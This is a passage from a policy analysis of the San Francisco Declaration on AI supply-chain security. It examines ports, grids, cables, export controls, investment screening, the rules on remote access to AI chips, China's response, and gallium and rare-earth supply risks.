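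The declaration calls on Australia to enforce its national policies more strongly against undue influence or control. Landbridge is already subject to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which lets a minister issue binding directions to an operator if the security service identifies a serious risk and other measures fail. Australia could therefore leave the lease in place, watch the operator closely and say it was meeting its commitment under the declaration. Albanese's promise goes further, but he made it eight months before Pax Silica existed. The declaration may give the government another argument for a sale, but it does not oblige the government to complete one or set a date.

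Haifa's Bayport terminal is more obviously part of a supply chain. Nearly all of Israel's imports by weight arrive by sea, and Bayport, which SIPG opened in September 2021, is one of the country's most modern container terminals. American officials objected because the terminal's staff and equipment might observe a nearby Israeli naval base and the US Sixth Fleet ships that visit Haifa. The Israeli press reported that Israel had declined a US Coast Guard offer to inspect the site.

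SIPG has much less control over Israeli trade than Landbridge has over Darwin's. Shippers can also use Ashdod in the south or the older port of Haifa, a few kilometres away, which the Indian company Adani and an Israeli partner bought in January 2023. COSCO stopped sailing to Israel in January 2024, during attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on ships in the Red Sea, but SIPG kept Bayport open. Changing the terminal's operator would not have prevented COSCO's withdrawal.

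Israel set up an advisory committee on foreign investment in 2019, four years after it awarded SIPG the contract. Stronger enforcement of that policy would affect future deals more than this one. For the existing terminal, Israel could check the cranes' remote connections, restrict who sees cargo data and refuse SIPG any expansion near the naval base. These measures would each reduce undue access or influence without breaking the contract, which has about twenty years left.

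The softer reading fits ANI's account better than a stricter one that would require governments to remove operators such as SIPG. The stricter reading relies on the signatories' listing "hostile control" as a danger. SIPG answers to a Chinese city government, so a terminal it runs might be under such control every day, whether or not anybody abuses it, and a government that accepts this arrangement until 2046 could hardly claim to be protecting the port. But this argument assumes that SIPG counts as hostile, which the signatories did not say, and treats a description of possible harm as an order to remove an operator. It is also difficult to believe that Israel or the UAE signed a promise to expel the Chinese companies from their terminals.

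### A city's electricity grid

A grid that supplies a million homes and one data centre is harder to classify than a port. ANI says that critical infrastructure supports "SI supply chains and essential services". If a system must support both, this grid qualifies because of the data centre. If supporting either is enough, it would qualify without the data centre, as would almost every city grid in the ten countries. No account specifies what minimum share of a grid's power must go to AI. Under Australian law, the grid would qualify with or without the data centre, because its million customers far exceed the threshold of 100,000.

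In deciding which part of the grid deserves special protection, a sensible government would look at the substation and lines that feed the data centre, and at how long the site could run on its own generators. It would treat the rest of the grid as before, because otherwise every local cable would count as an AI asset under the declaration.

Protecting AI supply chains can also conflict with protecting essential services. During a winter storm in February 2021, the utility in Austin, Texas, told Samsung and other chipmakers to shut down their factories so that homes could have the power. Samsung needed more than a month to return to normal production and put its losses at 300 to 400 billion won, then roughly $270 million to $360 million. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres and other users of 75 megawatts or more to let grid operators disconnect them in an emergency. The signatories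 want to protect both supply chains and essential services, but no account of the text specifies which comes first.

Data centres can themselves endanger the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. Protecting the grid where data centres are concentrated means placing duties on the data centres as well.

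Ownership of electricity networks raises the same problem as in Darwin. In 2014 China's State Grid completed its purchase of 60% of Jemena, which distributes electricity in north-west Melbourne. Two years later the Australian government blocked State Grid from taking control of Ausgrid, Sydney's main distributor, on security grounds. The different outcomes reflect a change in Australian policy more than a difference between the two grids. The declaration would support the later decision, but the published accounts of it include no requirement that Australia reopen the earlier one.

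### A cable that lands outside the coalition

The Pacific Light Cable Network runs from California to Taiwan and the Philippines, neither of which signed the San Francisco Declaration. Google and Meta, its American backers, originally planned to connect it to Hong Kong too. The US Justice Department opposed that link in 2020 because it feared that China could collect the data, and the companies left the link unused. The cable carries traffic between data centres, so it supports AI supply chains.

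The cable should count as critical infrastructure even though two of its landing points are outside the coalition, because the declaration's test is harm to the participating countries, wherever the damage happens. For example, in September 2025, cuts to cables in the Red Sea near the Saudi coast slowed internet connections in India and the UAE, and Microsoft warned users of its cloud service about delays. India and the UAE later signed the declaration, but Saudi Arabia did not.

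The signatories promise to enforce national policies, but those mostly apply only within each country's borders. The United States can set conditions for the landing station in California but cannot inspect the one in Taiwan without Taiwan's agreement. In international waters, a government has very limited powers over a foreign ship that drags its anchor across a cable.

Washington partly solved this problem through the companies. Before it licensed the Pacific Light cable, it made Google and Meta accept security agreements that govern access to the data and require regular risk assessments. These obligations also bind the companies at the other end of the cable. The agreements rest on American licensing law, and another signatory could set similar conditions for a cable that lands on its own coast. If a cable lands in none of the ten countries, they have to rely on the goodwill of the governments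 where it does land.

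## Keeping out hostile actors: national rules and the question of China

The security agreements for the Pacific Light cable are an example of national rules that limit what foreigners can do with a technology. The San Francisco Declaration leaves such rules to each government and calls for stronger enforcement of them against "undue access, influence or control", according to ANI's summary in Times of Oman.

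The phrase comes from the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, whose signatories recognised "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" against the same dangers. The word "respective" shows that they expected each government to have its own policies. The tone became firmer between December 2025 and November 2026, but each government still had its own policies.

### Who counts as a hostile actor

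Press accounts of the declaration contain no definition of "hostile actors". The term could cover a foreign intelligence service, a state-owned company, a private company working for a government, or a criminal gang that sells stolen chip designs. Nationality alone does not seem to make an actor hostile.

American law is more specific. A Commerce Department regulation names "foreign adversaries", including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, so an official can check whether a supplier comes from one. Britain drew up a shorter list for another purpose. When it opened a register of people and organisations working for foreign states in July 2025, it put Russia and Iran in the stricter tier, but not China.

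Other signatories have different enemies in mind. Israel would probably think of Iran first, South Korea of North Korea, and India of Pakistan as well as China. A common list of hostile actors would have forced the ten governments to settle these differences, and some might not have signed.

### Access, influence and control

Access means being able to see or use something without owning it. In August 2026 President Trump banned the acquisition of foreign-made equipment for managing the American power grid. Greig (2026) reports in *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns* that the White House feared hidden "backdoors" would let foreign governments reach the equipment remotely. A manufacturer with such a backdoor could read or change a substation's settings without owning any part of the grid.

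Someone with influence can affect another organisation's decisions without having the final say. In June 2024 the Australian government ordered five foreign shareholders with suspected links to China to sell their shares in Northern Minerals, a company developing a rare-earth mine. Together they held only about a tenth of the company, but one of them, the Yuxiao Fund, had tried to remove the company's chair.

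In 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, took control of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport, Wales. The British government reviewed the purchase and in November 2022 ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. The factory made fairly simple chips, but the government worried about losing know-how and the chance to make more advanced chips there.

The signatories object only to "undue" access, influence or control, since all three are normal in business. A repair engineer needs access to a machine, and a shareholder is supposed to have some influence. Foreign companies control most of Britain's car factories, and the government welcomes them. There is no common test for "undue", so each government applies its own.

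### Helping to enforce a rule without adopting it

Governments can cooperate on enforcement and still have different laws. Suppose the United States prohibits the sale of a server to a certain Chinese company and Singapore does not. Singapore could help enforce the American rule by telling American investigators where a shipment went, but the sale would stay legal in Singapore unless it adopted the rule itself.

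In February 2025 Singapore's government told parliament that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it would not tolerate companies using their links with Singapore to get round them. Later that month prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would receive servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Such deception is a crime in Singapore whether or not it breaks American export law.

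Japan went further in 2023, when it added chipmaking equipment to its own control list after the United States had restricted similar machines. A Japanese company now breaks the law if it ships a listed machine without a licence. Even then, Japan did not name China in the list.

The San Francisco Declaration supports the kind of help that Singapore gave. A government can also copy a partner's rule, but no published account of the text includes a promise to do so.

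### How export controls work

An export control is a national law that requires a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The details vary, but an exporter usually has to go through these steps:

1. Compare the item with the control list, which may contain numerical thresholds like those for AI chips.
2. Check the destination, since a chip that can go freely to Australia may need a licence for China.
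3. Check the customer. The United States, for example, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including Huawei, that face extra restrictions.
4. Ask what the customer will do with the item. Unlisted goods can also need a licence if the exporter knows that they are for a weapons programme.
5. Apply for a licence if one is necessary. Officials may approve the sale, refuse it or set conditions, such as a ban on resale.
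6. Keep records. Officials may later visit the customer to see whether the goods are still there.

Most countries' export controls largely stop applying once the goods have arrived. American controls, by contrast, often still apply when a buyer resells the goods to a third country, and they can cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology. A trader in Dubai who has never been to the United States can therefore violate American law. But American officials cannot search the trader's warehouse, which is the main reason Washington needs other governments' help with enforcement.

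### How investment screening works

Investment screening allows a government to review, block or attach conditions to foreign purchases of companies and assets. For example, a Chinese company might want to buy 30% of a British designer of AI chips. In AI and certain other sectors, British law requires anyone buying more than 25% of a company to notify the government first. Officials have 30 working days to clear the purchase or begin a full assessment. After a full assessment, they can approve the purchase, block it or attach conditions, such as barring the buyer from seeing the chip designs. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect.

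The American process has similar stages. A committee of government departments, led by the Treasury, has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. If it refers the case to the president, the president has 15 days to decide. The committee can also examine some small stakes that do not give control but come with a board seat or access to technical information.

Screening applies mainly to purchases. If the same Chinese company opened its own office in Cambridge and hired the designer's engineers, the British government would have no purchase to review. Export controls might then apply to the engineers' knowledge, though controlling knowledge is difficult.

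### Five signatories with different laws

The signatories' laws differ a great deal in strength.

| Signatory | Export controls | Investment screening |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed lists. Many rules follow American goods and technology abroad | Covers all sectors, including some small stakes. The president can block a deal |
| United Kingdom | Detailed lists, with extra controls on chip and quantum technology since 2024 | Buyers must notify the government of larger stakes in sensitive sectors. Ministers can also review other deals |
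| Singapore | Lists based on international ones. Also covers goods that only pass through the port | Buyers need approval for stakes of 12% or more in a small number of designated companies |
| India | A national list, largely in line with international ones | Aimed at investors from countries that share a land border with India, including China |
| UAE | A law mainly against the spread of weapons, which also covers re-exports | No general screening law. Regulators control foreign ownership in a few strategic activities |

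India's rule on investment from neighbouring countries is unusually direct. It does not mention China, but few people doubted that China was the target. The government introduced the rule in April 2020 to prevent opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic, and began to apply it much more strictly after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the border that June. American and Japanese companies buying Indian firms face no comparable security review.

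The UAE government has more power than the written law suggests. State funds and members of the ruling families control many of the companies that matter for AI. The chairman of G42, the country's leading AI company, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2023, American officials worried about G42's Chinese connections. After negotiations, the company agreed to phase out Chinese hardware and its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings, changes that would have required a new law elsewhere.

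The signatories promise to enforce their national policies, so their commitment is only as strong as those policies. Britain could use its law to stop a Chinese purchase of a data-centre company. The UAE could enforce its written rules perfectly and still have no legal reason to examine the same purchase in Dubai, because none of those rules covers it.

### A Chinese customer in a Japanese data centre

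In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Osaka. American rules prevented Nvidia from selling these chips to Tencent in China, but this arrangement was legal. The chips belonged to a Japanese company, Datasection, and stayed in Japan. The site had about 15,000 of them, and Tencent rented most of the capacity through an intermediary.

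According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Letting a Chinese company use a chip remotely therefore did not count as an export, although sending it the chip or a copy of a program did.

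The bureau narrowed this exemption in a rule on remote access issued on 16 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

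Wiley Rein gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. The bureau uses the same measure for single chips, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The number of H100s that a Chinese customer could rent before reaching the threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. If all 15,000 chips in Osaka were B200s, they would total 540 million, 45 times the threshold. A Chinese start-up that rents a few dozen chips would stay well below it.

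Suppose Datasection now orders more of these chips to serve Tencent. The server maker has to consider who will use them, even though the contract may name only the intermediary. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by deliberately not asking. If the evidence indicates that Tencent will use the chips and the amount is above the threshold, the seller has to apply for a licence.

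The seller and the bureau may find it difficult to learn the facts from abroad, and Japan could help. Japanese officials could find out who owns the intermediary, share customs records that show how many servers arrived and whether any left again, let American officials visit the site, and prosecute anyone who lied to a supplier about the customer. These steps would help enforce the American rule without changing what Japanese law allows. But if Japan required its own licence for renting computing power to Chinese companies, it would be adopting the rule.

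Published accounts of the declaration mention none of these measures. The closest passage is the signatories' closing statement, quoted by ANI, that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Japan could reasonably conclude from this that it should answer a well-founded American request for information, but it would be much harder to read it as an instruction to end Tencent's contract.

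The two governments might also disagree about whether Tencent's access is "undue". In January 2025 the US Defense Department put Tencent on a list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military, which Tencent denies. A Japanese official could see Tencent as a video game company that spends heavily on cloud computing. Datasection would also lose an important customer if Tencent lost access.

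The other nine signatories did not write the American rule, and nothing suggests that they approved it in San Francisco. According to Wiley Rein, the bureau is accepting comments on the rule for 60 days after publication, and some companies have 90 days to comply with certain parts. Governments and companies in countries that host data centres can use the comment period to ask for changes.

### Is China the hostile actor?

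The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times notes, but there is a good argument that it was written mainly with China in mind.

Explaining the purpose of Pax Silica in December 2025, Helberg told Politico that no existing group of countries discussed the AI economy and how to compete with China in it. Helberg also hoped that a common approach would block China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, by keeping ports and transport corridors out of Chinese hands. When Pax Silica expanded in June 2026, Jewish Insider described its aim as reducing global dependence on China.

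In August the State Department prepared a letter to the 35 governments, including Qatar and the UAE, that had signed the June statement on AI policy. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that they were to choose between the American coalition and China's competing framework. The letter suggests that, at least in August, Washington did not think these governments had already chosen.

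The wording of the declaration also suggests that it is aimed at China. American, European and Japanese officials have used "non-market policies and practices" for years to describe Chinese subsidies and state-owned companies, usually without naming China. The founding declaration also mentions "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", a standard complaint about Chinese industry. These phrases don't fit Iran or North Korea, because neither floods world markets with cheap goods.

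China can steal or buy technology, manufacture with it and cut off supplies to others. Few other countries could do everything the signatories fear. North Korea's hackers can steal a chip design, but the country has no factory that could make the chip. Russia can damage a cable, but it does not dominate the supply of many components.

Most newspapers drew the same conclusion. The Financial Times presented the agreement as a way of keeping AI supply chains safe from China. Maxwell (2026) used similar language for readers in San Francisco in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. The Indian news agency PTI was more careful. In *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a report that Deccan Chronicle carried, it mentioned competition with China only as the background to the agreement. In the UAE, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration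 for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) introduced it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

The press coverage is the weakest part of the argument. Journalists were interpreting the same text and listening to the same American officials, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Helberg's statements and the history of the wording are much better evidence, and together they make it very likely that the United States had China in mind. The other nine governments must have known this when they signed.

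### Have the signatories agreed to exclude China?

Excluding China would require the ten governments to promise something specific, such as refusing certain sales or removing Chinese suppliers. No account of the declaration contains such a promise, though the governments may still share a worry about China.

Some analysts see Pax Silica as designed to exclude. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says the founding declaration aims to set a "political and material perimeter". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that others have called the group a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It adds that the State Department has consistently presented the initiative as more about AI than chips. At the launch, the department said Pax Silica was not about isolating others.

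The signatories' dealings with China are better evidence of what they think they agreed to.

Of the five signatories considered here, India is the most suspicious of China. It banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020 and kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks. But India's electronics industry needs Chinese parts and expertise, so the government admits some Chinese companies case by case. In 2025 it allowed Longcheer, a Chinese manufacturer, to take 26% of a joint venture with the Indian company Dixon.

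South Korea could hardly exclude China without hurting its own chipmakers. Samsung produces a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its working memory in Wuxi. The United States decided to end the factories' standing permission to receive American equipment, effective at the end of 2025. The South Korean government negotiated to keep them supplied, and Washington agreed to annual approvals. President Lee Jae-myung visited Beijing in January 2026, less than a month after South Korea signed the founding declaration.

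In November 2025 AI Singapore, the government's national AI programme, released a language model for South-East Asia built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had based earlier versions on American models. Downloading a Chinese model does not give China any sensitive technology, so this is compatible with the declaration. But it would be odd if Singapore had agreed to shut China out of its AI supply chain.

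The Gulf states trade with both sides and have sought different things from each. Qatar agreed in 2022 and 2023 to supply two Chinese state companies with liquefied natural gas for 27 years. The UAE's telecom operators use Huawei equipment in their 5G networks, although G42 gave up Chinese hardware more than two years before the San Francisco Declaration in order to get American chips.

All of this conduct except G42's would be hard to explain if the signatories regarded China as a whole as a hostile actor. Most of it took place before November 2026, so a change of policy is still possible. A common list of forbidden customers or new laws in several of the ten countries against renting computing power to Chinese companies would be signs of such a change, but neither has appeared so far. For now, it seems more likely that the signatories agreed to watch for the same dangers and left each government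 to decide which Chinese companies are dangerous.

### China's objection

The Chinese foreign ministry replied on 16 November, the day after the signing, with arguments it had used before. It called AI a common asset of humanity and objected to ideological dividing lines and exclusive blocs, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

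The newspaper itself argues that programmers around the world improve AI together by sharing open-source code, while companies in several countries make the hardware and need large markets for the finished products. It says that if governments force China out of the supply chain, costs will rise, development will take longer, and their own companies will lose customers. The Chinese-language version calls this exclusion 去中国化, literally "removing China."

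The point about costs is largely correct. A manufacturer that buys only from friendly countries often has to pay more, since it would already be using those suppliers if they were cheaper. Companies also lose sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The newspaper also cites a June 2026 Associated Press report that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

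The claim that innovation would slow is less certain. Lost sales leave Nvidia with less money for research, but a second supplier in another country can also bring new ideas. China's own policy also weakens the objection, since the country restricts exports of critical minerals and has spent years replacing foreign chips and software with Chinese ones. The newspaper itself writes that China will not surrender control over critical technologies, which is close to what the ten signatories want for themselves.

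The commentary is also inconsistent about the declaration's power. It describes the principles of Pax Silica as "feeble" against the forces of a global industry in one passage and as a constraint on development in another. If the declaration changed nothing, it could not raise anyone's costs. The objection would be stronger against actual measures, such as the American rule on remote access, than against the declaration.

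The signatories have responded mainly with an argument about independence. According to ANI, the State Department believes no country can secure the foundations of the new technology alone. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, used the term "Collaborative Sovereignty" to mean that countries protect their technological independence by working together. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In the AI era, true technological sovereignty is not built in isolation." The news site's account of the agreement mentions reducing dependence on outside suppliers and preventing leaks of knowledge, but not China.

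Neither answer deals with the cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers. The signatories could treat this cost as insurance, which is worth paying for when a sudden loss of supply would be very expensive. That argument is reasonable for a few components that are hard to replace, but weak for ordinary cables and screws. A government would have to weigh the costs for each product, and the declaration gives no figures to start from.

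President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, after the signing, but no account of the declaration reports that either of them mentioned it. Science and Technology Daily's commentaries of 24 and 25 November did not quote Xi on the subject. The most senior Chinese response they cited was the foreign ministry's.

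## Economic coercion, supply disruption and critical minerals

Even if a government keeps all its chip designs from hostile actors, its factories can still stop if they can't get a metal that comes almost entirely from China. The San Francisco Declaration covers this danger under the headings of economic coercion, supply-chain disruptions, and non-market policies and practices.

The signatories "recognised the importance of addressing" economic coercion, supply disruption and critical minerals, according to ANI's summary in Times of Oman. 凤凰网 makes the stronger claim that they agreed to respond to these issues jointly. ANI's version is probably closer to the declaration's text, because ANI worked from the State Department's release and the phrase is typical of such documents. That wording does not commit any signatory to a particular response.

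### Three different problems

Economic coercion means using trade or supply as a threat or punishment to change another government's policy. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim, and shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped. Japan released the captain within days, and the shipments resumed about two months later. China denied ordering an embargo, which shows how hard coercion can be to prove.

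The accounts of the declaration do not define economic coercion, but a 2023 EU law has a usable definition. Under that law, a foreign government commits economic coercion if it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. An ordinary tariff to protect steelmakers would not qualify, because it comes without a demand.

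Supplies can be disrupted without anyone making a demand or being at fault. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan closed two plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. Customers needed spare stocks and other suppliers, and they had no government to negotiate with or punish.

Non-market policies and practices are measures that let companies produce, sell or invest without regard to profit, such as subsidies for surplus factories. According to ANI's summary, the signatories are concerned only with those that "distort competition and affect investment and innovation". In the early 2010s Chinese producers, including the state-owned company Chalco, expanded gallium production much faster than demand grew. The price fell by more than half, and producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. State support was probably only part of the reason,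 since gallium is a by-product of aluminium production and China has the world's largest aluminium industry.

In the gallium case, overcapacity drove out competitors and left a single dominant supplier. That supplier's government can now threaten its customers, and an accident at a few Chinese plants would hurt those customers too.

### Gallium and rare earths in AI hardware

AI processors consist mostly of silicon, but the equipment around them needs other materials. Gallium nitride chips convert electricity efficiently in server power supplies, and gallium arsenide lasers send data through short optical cables between servers. Hard drives and some cooling fans contain neodymium magnets. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. Erbium, another rare earth, amplifies the light in long-distance fibre-optic cables. Chipmakers also use rare earth compounds: they polish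 wafers with cerium oxide and protect the inside of their etching machines with yttrium oxide.

| Mineral | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | No separate mines, because it is a by-product | 99% of primary production |
| Rare earths for magnets | About 60% | About 91% |

These 2024 estimates come from the US Geological Survey for gallium and the International Energy Agency for rare earths. China's lead is much larger in refining than in mining. Australia and the United States both mine rare earths, but for years the American mine sent most of its output to China for processing.

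The amounts are tiny. World production of primary gallium in 2024 was about 760 tonnes, enough to fill some thirty lorries. At $500 a kilogram it would have been worth:

760,000 kg × $500 = $380 million

The U.S. Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exporting gallium and germanium, both used in electronics, could reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, mostly because of gallium. An export ban therefore costs China little in lost sales compared with the damage to its customers, at least until they find another supplier.

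### China's export controls

China began requiring licences for gallium exports in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Several rounds of controls followed in 2025.

| Announced | Chinese measure | After the truce of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Still in force |
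| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | On hold until 27 November 2026 |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals | Still in force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them | Still in force, with easier terms for some customers |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for processing equipment, and rules on foreign-made products | On hold until 10 November 2026 |

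The April controls came two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world. They applied to buyers everywhere, so Japanese and Indian companies suffered from a dispute between the United States and China. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran out of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan.

In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value. For a chipmaking machine worth $100 million, the threshold would have been:

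$100,000,000 × 0.001 = $100,000

A Japanese company could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to sell such a machine to South Korea. Chinese officials also planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. These controls resembled the American rules that apply to US technology abroad, which China had faced for years.

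Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October measures for a year and then did the same with its ban on gallium exports to the United States, while Washington reduced some tariffs and suspended a new export rule. The ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration five days after the first Chinese suspension was due to end and twelve days before the second was due to end.

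Published accounts of the declaration do not mention whether Beijing extended either suspension. Even with an extension, customers would still depend on Chinese officials, because the truce left the licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025 in place. A buyer in Texas could order Chinese gallium again after November 2025, but the supplier still had to apply for a licence.

### If Japan lost its gallium

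In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces, and to anyone else in Japan who would use them to strengthen its military. The dispute had begun two months earlier, when Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. The restricted goods include gallium. Suppose Beijing now stops all gallium exports to Japan, including those to civilian factories, until Takaichi withdraws the remark.

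This would be a clear case of economic coercion because it combines a harmful measure with a demand. If Beijing instead blamed a shortage of licensing staff, the other nine signatories would first have to agree on what was happening.

They could begin by sharing stocks. Japan has kept public reserves of rare metals since 1983. The US government had no gallium reserve when China introduced its licences in 2023, but in February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals backed by a loan of up to $10 billion. But China's ban of December 2024 also forbade companies in other countries from passing Chinese gallium to the United States. If Beijing added a similar clause for Japan, a Korean company that helped a Japanese customer could lose its own supply.

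Buyers could also redirect orders to producers outside China. The Australian, Japanese and American governments are backing a plant at Alcoa's aluminium works in Wagerup, Western Australia, with a planned output of 100 tonnes of gallium a year. To see how much this would help, imagine that Japan uses 12 tonnes of new gallium a month and has 24 tonnes in reserve. The reserve alone would last two months. If Wagerup were running and sent half its output to Japan, about 4 tonnes a month, the reserve would last:

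24 ÷ (12 − 4) = 3 months

These figures for Japan are illustrative, but the pattern is realistic. A new plant provides extra time, and more recycling would add some more, because factories that make gallium chips already recover a lot of their scrap.

Retaliating together would be the hardest choice. The United States held back jet-engine parts and chip-design software from China in mid-2025, and Japan could do the same with some of its chipmaking chemicals. But South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, and Qatar sells China gas under long contracts. The South Korean and Qatari governments would have reason to fear Beijing's reply and might prefer a legal complaint. The United States, the EU and Japan brought one to the World Trade Organization in 2012 over China's limits on rare-earth exports. They won, but China did not drop its quotas until January 2015, which would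 be too long for a chip factory to wait for a metal it needs.

None of these steps appears in the published accounts of the declaration, which describe no formula for sharing stocks, no order of priority among customers and no promise to retaliate. Japan could remind its partners that protecting supply chains is "a shared endeavour", but they could still decline to share their gallium without breaking any commitment that ANI reports.

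### An agreement with a timetable

Japan can ask for something more definite under another agreement, the supply-chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. Fourteen countries signed it in November 2023, also in San Francisco, and it took effect in February 2024. They include six of the declaration's ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The other four, Israel, Qatar, the UAE and the United Kingdom, do not belong to it.

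The members set up a Crisis Response Network of officials from each government. A member that faces or expects a serious shortage can call an emergency meeting, which should take place within 15 days. The members then discuss how to help, such as by finding other suppliers, buying goods jointly or speeding up customs checks. They also had to list the sectors and goods that matter most to them, to avoid arguing about what is critical when a crisis begins.

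| | Indo-Pacific supply-chain agreement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | International agreement | Joint statement |
| Emergency meeting | Within 15 days of a request | None reported |
| Permanent bodies | A council, a crisis network and a labour board | Five working groups, proposed |
| Duty to share stocks | No | None reported |
| Duty to retaliate | No | None reported |

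In the Japanese scenario, officials would have met by the middle of the first month, while the reserve was still more than half full. They would not have had to send any gallium, because the agreement obliges them only to talk and to consider helping. The timetable would also be of little use if the United States, the largest member, lost interest. Trump promised in 2023 to kill the wider framework, which Joe Biden had started.

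The ten governments could copy the useful parts without writing a treaty. A list of contacts, a deadline for meeting and a joint count of gallium reserves would fit on two pages. The United States and Japan took a similar step in October 2025, when they agreed to create a rapid response group for critical minerals.

### The time and cost of a second supplier

According to ANI, the signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" in the longer term through diversified and trusted supply chains. In its summary of an Australian report, the Indian news agency IANS describes the aims as diversifying the sources of critical materials, strengthening trusted manufacturing and improving cooperation between the participating countries (*India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech*, 2026). Neither account gives a date or a target, such as a maximum share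 for any one supplier.

Experience outside China suggests that a date would have to be well into the future. In April 2022, the Australian mining company Iluka decided to build a rare-earth refinery at Eneabba, Western Australia. It expected to spend A$1.0–1.2 billion and start production in 2025, but later raised the estimate to A$1.7–1.8 billion and moved the start to 2027. The project was delayed even though Iluka had a stockpile of suitable minerals at the site and did not need to open a new mine first. Most of the money comes from Australian government loans.

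Rare earths are difficult to separate because they are chemically similar. A refinery dissolves the ore concentrate in acid and mixes the liquid with a solvent that picks up one element slightly more readily than the others. Operators repeat the solvent step hundreds of times to get a pure product, and the process leaves large amounts of waste, some of it radioactive. Chinese engineers have decades of practice at this, and since December 2023 their government has banned the export of technology for extracting and separating rare earths.

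A gallium unit is much simpler to build at an existing aluminium or zinc plant. Korea Zinc plans to spend 55.7 billion won, roughly $40 million, on one at its smelter in Onsan, South Korea. It expects to make about 15 tonnes a year from 2028, equal to 2% of world output in 2024. The unit's main risk is price. If China floods the market again, the unit will lose money, as the German and Hungarian producers did.

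The International Energy Agency has estimated that new minerals projects outside the dominant countries cost about 50% more to build. Somebody has to cover the difference. In July 2025 the US Defense Department promised MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for the mixture of neodymium and praseodymium that goes into magnets. The market price was then about $60. At that price the government would pay:

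$110 − $60 = $50 a kilogram, or $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes

A guaranteed price is also a non-market policy, since it keeps companies in business that might otherwise fail. In February 2026, Vice President JD Vance proposed that allied countries form a trade zone with minimum prices for critical minerals. A signatory could defend this by saying that it aims to end a monopoly, not create one. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the purpose of a subsidy, and China's subsidies also have purposes. The declaration's language on non-market practices will be hard to apply consistently unless the signatories explain which kinds of support they accept.

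Japan's record shows that diversification can work if a government is patient. After the 2010 embargo, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company building a refinery in Malaysia. In 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to commercially produce separated dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat. Over those fifteen years, Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60%. The suspension of China's newest controls was supposed to last one year, far less time than Japan needed to make that reduction.

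### Dependence on the United States

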